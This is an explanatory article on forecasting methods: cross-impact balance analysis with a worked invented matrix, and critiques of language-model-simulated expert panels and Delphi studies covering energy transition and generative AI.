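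The pilot presented the puzzles from easiest to hardest, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. In a different order, more experts might have given estimates that did not rise with difficulty. If organisers gave different experts different puzzles in random order, a rising trend would be better evidence that solving harder puzzles indicates greater risk.

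Organisers can avoid long chains by asking about the final outcome directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI systems gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. This approach takes far fewer questions, so a larger panel is feasible. But the fivefold increase doesn't show which step the experts thought AI would make easier, and two experts with the same answer may have imagined different events.

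Trials that compare people's performance with and without AI would provide more direct evidence about individual steps. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such trials in cybersecurity, so that the experts' estimates can be checked against the results. But trials can test only existing AI systems, and the experts disagreed most about what more capable ones would do.

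## A cross-impact matrix filled in by a simulated panel

Murray and colleagues gave eight of their nine cyberattack models to a language model because human experts had time for only one. Filling in a full pairwise matrix takes even more of an expert's time. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had one language model play five experts and fill in a complete matrix. They studied Germany's energy transition, not AI, and their preprint has not been peer-reviewed, but the procedure would work the same way for a list of AI developments.

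Ross and Ross used cross-impact balances, a method that scores how factors affect one another without using probabilities.

### How cross-impact balances work

Weimer-Jehle developed the method in 2001. Critics had objected that earlier cross-impact methods fed rough expert judgements into complex calculations. His method needs only addition and comparison.

It replaces events, which either happen or don't, with factors that can each be in one of several states. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. A scenario consists of one state for every factor.

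To test a scenario, a program adds up the scores that each state receives from the states chosen for the other factors. The scenario is **consistent** if, for every factor, the chosen state has the highest sum. (Ties are allowed.)

The matrix below is invented. It has three factors with two states each, and each row shows how one state affects the states in the columns.

| | Automated research: rare | Automated research: common | AI progress: slow | AI progress: fast | Spare computing: scarce | Spare computing: plentiful |
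|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated research: rare** | – | – | +2 | −2 | −3 | +3 |
| **Automated research: common** | – | – | −2 | +2 | +3 | −3 |
| **AI progress: slow** | +2 | −2 | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| **AI progress: fast** | −2 | +2 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| **Spare computing: scarce** | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| **Spare computing: plentiful** | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | – | – |

Automated research speeds up progress but uses a lot of computing power for experiments. Fast progress produces better research systems and attracts investment in chips. Plentiful computing power helps both research and progress.

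Take the scenario in which automated research is common, progress is fast and spare computing power is scarce:

| Factor | Sum for the first state | Sum for the second state | Chosen state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | Rare: −2 + 1 = −1 | Common: +2 − 1 = +1 | Common |
| AI progress | Slow: −2 + 1 = −1 | Fast: +2 − 1 = +1 | Fast |
| Spare computing | Scarce: +3 − 2 = +1 | Plentiful: −3 + 2 = −1 | Scarce |

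Every chosen state has the higher sum, so the scenario is consistent. If computing power were plentiful instead, the sums in the last row would stay the same and "scarce" would still have the higher sum, so that scenario is inconsistent. Of the eight possible scenarios, the only other consistent one is the opposite of the first, with rare automated research, slow progress and plentiful computing power.

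The method doesn't show which of the two is more likely. The scores also have no fixed zero. If an expert adds 1 to both scores for the effect of common automated research on the states of computing power, the consistent scenarios stay the same, because only the difference between the two scores matters.

With many factors, a program can't check every scenario. Instead it starts from one scenario, moves badly fitting factors to their highest-scoring states and repeats this until nothing changes. Weimer-Jehle describes several versions of this search, which can behave differently. Suppose automated research is rare, progress is fast and computing power is scarce. If the program changes every badly fitting factor at once, all three factors flip back and forth forever. If it changes only the worst-fitting factor each time, it reaches the first consistent scenario in three steps. The choice of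 version can affect how often a simulation ends in each consistent scenario, but not which scenarios are consistent.

### Direct and indirect effects

Experts should score only direct effects, because the sums already account for indirect ones. In the example, common automated research has a direct effect of −3 on plentiful computing power. A panellist might reason that automated research also speeds up progress, which attracts investment in chips, and judge that indirect effect to be +2. If the panellist then enters −1 instead of −3, the indirect effect is counted twice.

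The panellist's reasoning is correct, but the matrix now counts the investment twice, once in the row for automated research and again in the row for fast progress. The sum for plentiful computing power becomes −1 + 2 = +1, and the sum for scarce computing power becomes −1. If the panellist scores rare automated research in the same way, both consistent scenarios change, with computing power plentiful when progress is fast and scarce when progress is slow. This is the reverse of what the panellist's beliefs imply.

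Weimer-Jehle gives an example in which indirect effects emerge without anyone scoring them. Five acquaintances can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 243 scenarios. Only two are consistent. Tom and Ray don't influence each other, but they hold the same opinion in both scenarios because the same two people influence them.

*Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis* (Stankov, Useche and colleagues, 2021) describes how to keep indirect effects out of experts' answers. In the standard question, experts suppose that they know only one thing about a city, for example that car use is high. They then judge whether the direct influence of car use on physical activity is a hint that physical activity is low.

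In their study of 11 factors in urban health, Stankov and colleagues first asked experts whether one factor in each pair directly influences the other. They also asked experts familiar with causal diagrams whether they could draw an arrow straight from one to the other. If the answer was no, every score for that pair was zero. If it was yes, the expert picked a graph showing the shape of the effect.

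One graph covers both states of the cause, which saves a question and discourages experts from assuming that the two states have opposite effects. For example, high car use might greatly reduce physical activity while low car use does little to raise it. In the invented matrix above, the two states always have equal and opposite effects, which keeps the arithmetic short but would be surprising in real answers.

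Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which factors the matrix includes. If AI progress were not in the matrix, −1 would be the right score for the effect of automated research on computing power, because no other row would include the investment. Organisers who add or remove a factor therefore have to review the scores between the other factors.

Other methods calculate the indirect effects separately. In *EXIT*, experts describe only direct interactions, and a program calculates how each factor affects the others through the whole network. *Stability of cross impact matrices* reports that including indirect paths can greatly change which factors rank as most influential. Rankings that use only row sums, like Enzer's measure of dominance, can therefore miss a factor that acts mainly through other factors.

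### One model as five experts

Ross and Ross used Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, to play all five experts. Their fields were policy and regulation, technology and supply, infrastructure and markets, society and behaviour, and the European and global context. Ross and Ross instructed the experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but also to settle on one answer for every item.

The simulated panel chose 15 factors, such as policy stringency, renewables deployment and public acceptance, and gave each factor three states. The factors form 210 ordered pairs, each with nine combinations of states, so the matrix needs 1,890 scores. At two minutes per score, a human expert would take 63 hours to fill it in once. The model also gave each score a confidence code from 1 (least confident) to 5 (most).

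The panel added a rule for an effect that pairwise scores alone can't represent because it depends on two factors at once. When public acceptance is high, fast permitting's score for promoting a strong electricity grid rises by one point.

This was not a Delphi study. The model generated the experts' discussion, and the program recorded one agreed score for each cell. There are no separate final answers to calculate an interquartile range from, so the confidence codes are the only numerical measure of uncertainty about the scores.

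The panel may also have counted some indirect effects. Ross and Ross explain that the panel used Germany's emissions path as a stand-in for deployment and learning when it scored that path's effect on technology costs. But renewables deployment is also one of the 15 factors. If the panel gave it a direct effect on technology costs too, the matrix counts part of that effect twice. That could make a future with low emissions and cheap technology look more self-reinforcing than the panel's reasoning justifies.

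### From confidence codes to sampled matrices

Ross and Ross then ran 10,000 simulations of the period from 2025 to 2050, in five-year steps. Chance made each run different, as in the Monte Carlo runs of the first cross-impact matrices, but here the scores also varied.

For each run, the program replaced every score with a random value centred on it. The standard deviation depended on the score's confidence code, from 0.2 for code 5 to 1.5 for code 1. The program raised values below −3 to −3 and lowered values above +3 to +3.

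Suppose the agreed score is +1 and the random values follow a normal curve. With code 5, 95 per cent of them lie between about 0.6 and 1.4. With code 1, about a quarter lie below zero, which turns an effect the panel thought helpful into a harmful one. The standard deviations grow to 1.5 times their original size by 2050, when about a third of the draws with code 1 are negative.

Because of the limits, a score of +3 with code 1 can fall but can't rise, so its average drops to about 2.4. Sampling therefore weakens the strongest effects if the panel is unsure of them.

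The program also applied two kinds of random shock. Structural shocks changed the scores again in every period, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Dynamic shocks changed the sums, and part of each one carried over into the next period. Some factors, including public acceptance and policy stringency, could also change state at random between periods.

It is unclear what would make a standard deviation of 0.2 correct, because impact scores have no unit and nobody can observe their true values. The confidence codes show which scores the model treated as more certain, but their conversion to standard deviations is an assumption.

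The simulated panel also agreed on how large the structural shocks should be and how fast the uncertainty should grow, so the same model was used both to fill in the matrix and to help set how severely it was tested.

### What the robustness tests found

Ross and Ross define robustness as the share of runs in which a scenario remains consistent after the scores change, but report no value for it. Their charts show the share of runs on a path to net-zero emissions, which rises towards 2050. The bands around these shares reflect only the simulation's random error, which is at most about one percentage point either way with 10,000 runs.

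Three weeks later, Andrew Ross, one of the two authors, tested the same matrix further in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026). He found that the original scores produce one dominant stable scenario, with emissions on a net-zero path, a strong grid and high investment. If the program let each period settle completely, most periods would end in that scenario.

To make the paths more varied, Ross stopped each period after at most seven changes of state. In one set of runs, 43 per cent of the periods then ended in an inconsistent scenario. Some of the variety therefore comes from stopping early and is a poor guide to how uncertain the scores are.

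In another set of 500 runs, Ross sampled the scores as before but let their standard deviations grow sixfold by 2050, and added both kinds of shock. High emissions were the outcome in 14 of these runs (2.8 per cent) but hardly ever in the other sets.

That share is surprisingly small given how noisy the scores were. By 2050, a score of +1 would turn negative in about 46 per cent of draws with code 1, and in about 20 per cent even with code 5. But the program drew every score independently, and independent errors tend to cancel out. Each state receives scores from 14 other factors. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.30, the error in their sum has a standard deviation of only about 1.1, whereas if all 14 scores are 0.30 too high, the sum is 4.2 too high.

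A model that is generally too optimistic about the energy transition would make shared errors of this kind. Ross tested one unfavourable version of the matrix, which weakened the scores supporting net-zero emissions, a strong grid and high investment. High emissions remained rare in this version, which comes closest to a test for shared optimism. But the test multiplied scores by positive numbers, which never changes their sign, so it could not show what would happen if the model had mistaken a harmful effect for a helpful one.

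Ross did not run a full sensitivity analysis, and he notes that 2.8 per cent is not a validated probability of high emissions. He also warns against treating expert judgements as a tested model of how an economy changes just because a program steps them through time.

### A language-model Delphi on generative AI

In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) used a simulated panel to explore the future of generative AI. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini played both the organiser and the panellists. A program randomly chose each panellist's nationality, education and professional experience, and put them in the model's instructions.

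In each of five rounds, the panellists answered open questions. The organiser turned their answers into 1-to-5 rating questions, then used the average ratings to write new open questions. Another program removed questions that were too similar to others.

Bertolotti and Mari changed the questions from round to round, so their study can't show whether feedback brought answers closer together. They also didn't collect scores for how one development affects another. But they ran four versions of the study three times each and recorded which of 14 topics came up in each run. Human panels can't be repeated in the same way because people remember the first attempt.

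Geopolitics and collaboration appeared in all 12 runs, economic disparities in 11, ethics in nine and privacy in only two. The next table counts the topics on which all three runs of a version matched, meaning the topic appeared in all three or in none.

| Simulated panellists | Responses per panellist | Topics on which all three runs matched (out of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 9 |
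| 15 | 5 | 6 |
| 15 | 15 | 7 |

The runs with larger panels were less repeatable, perhaps because more panellists raised more minor topics, which appeared in some runs by chance. With three runs per version, the pattern could also be luck. Either way, anyone who ran the study only once would not know which minor topics would turn up again.

A topic that appears in every run may reflect the model or the questions more than the world. Every discussion began with geopolitical tension or economic disparities, and Bertolotti and Mari could not tell whether their opening questions or the model's own tendencies caused this. GPT-4o mini's knowledge ended in October 2023, but the runs took place in February 2025, so all 12 runs lacked the same later information and repeating the study could not supply it.

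One run predicted that a technique called graph-guided generative adversarial networks would play an important role. Bertolotti and Mari noticed that the model's account of the technique was confused, but the prediction was still in the results after five rounds of simulated expert discussion.

### How many experts is a simulated panel worth?

Bertolotti and Mari argue that simulated panels largely avoid the bandwagon effect, because no panellist has a stronger personality than the others. But panellists that all come from one model can also agree because they started with the same knowledge and the same mistakes, and removing social pressure doesn't change that.

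A standard formula shows how much such dependence matters. If *n* panellists make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two panellists' errors is ρ, their average answer is as accurate as the average of this many independent panellists:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 5 panellists | 15 panellists | 100 panellists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
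| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When panellists' errors have a correlation of 0.8, a hundred panellists are together little more accurate than one. Human experts' errors are correlated too, as the economic forecasters' were. Neither simulated-panel study measured this correlation, but it is probably high when the same model plays every role. Different instructions may draw out different considerations, but they don't give the model any new knowledge.

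The spread of simulated answers also depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Bertolotti and Mari set it to 0.7 and wrote that its effect deserved a separate study. If an organiser can widen or narrow the interquartile range by changing a setting, the range is not a reliable measure of how uncertain the subject is.

Using several models should help. *(Ψ) PSI-Delphi*, a December 2025 technical report by Khan and Prithula, describes a panel of three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3). In their example, the models rate how strongly regulators should protect students, data and other parts of education when schools use generative AI. Between rounds, each model receives the average score and the others' anonymous scores and reasons, much as human panellists do.

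Khan and Prithula also ask each model to restate the task before scoring, and they exclude models that have misunderstood it. A pairwise study could use the same check to see whether a model can tell direct effects from indirect ones. But different models learn from much of the same public text, so they may still share errors. Khan and Prithula stop the rounds when statistical measures show enough agreement, but shared errors can also produce that agreement.

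### Cost, records and repeatability

The strongest argument for simulated panels is that they are faster and cheaper. Ross and Ross expect a new set of scenarios to take days instead of months, and they hope this will help regions that can't afford large expert panels. An organiser could also change the list of factors and fill in the whole matrix again, which would be impractical with busy human experts.

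Ross and Ross published more than 250,000 words of transcripts covering every stage of their study, so a reader who doubts a score can look up the reasons the model gave for it. If the reasons for a supposedly direct effect mention another factor on the list, the panel may have counted an indirect effect. A program could search for such cases. But the reasons are generated text, like the scores, and don't necessarily explain how the model arrived at a number.

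Ross and Ross could have made more use of the third advantage, repeatability. Their 10,000 runs all start from one matrix, which Ross used again in his follow-up. Adding random noise to one matrix doesn't show whether a second simulated workshop would choose the same 15 factors or give the same scores. They say parallel runs would take little extra effort, so it would be worth filling in the matrix 20 times, with several models, and comparing the results cell by cell.

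That would show how stable the scores are, but not whether they are right. Ross and Ross report no comparison with human experts or real outcomes. In the cyber-risk studies, simulated panels estimated probabilities fairly well but often gave ranges that were too narrow. This is some reason to use a simulated panel's best estimates as a first draft, but much less reason to trust its confidence codes.

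Organisers could check part of the energy matrix by picking 10 of the 210 pairs at random and asking two separate panels of human experts for all 90 scores, which would take each expert about three hours per round. If the simulated scores differed from each human panel's medians no more than the two panels' medians differed from each other, that would be encouraging. They could also check whether scores with code 5 were closer to the human medians than scores with code 1. If they weren't, the sampled matrices would have the most noise in the wrong places.
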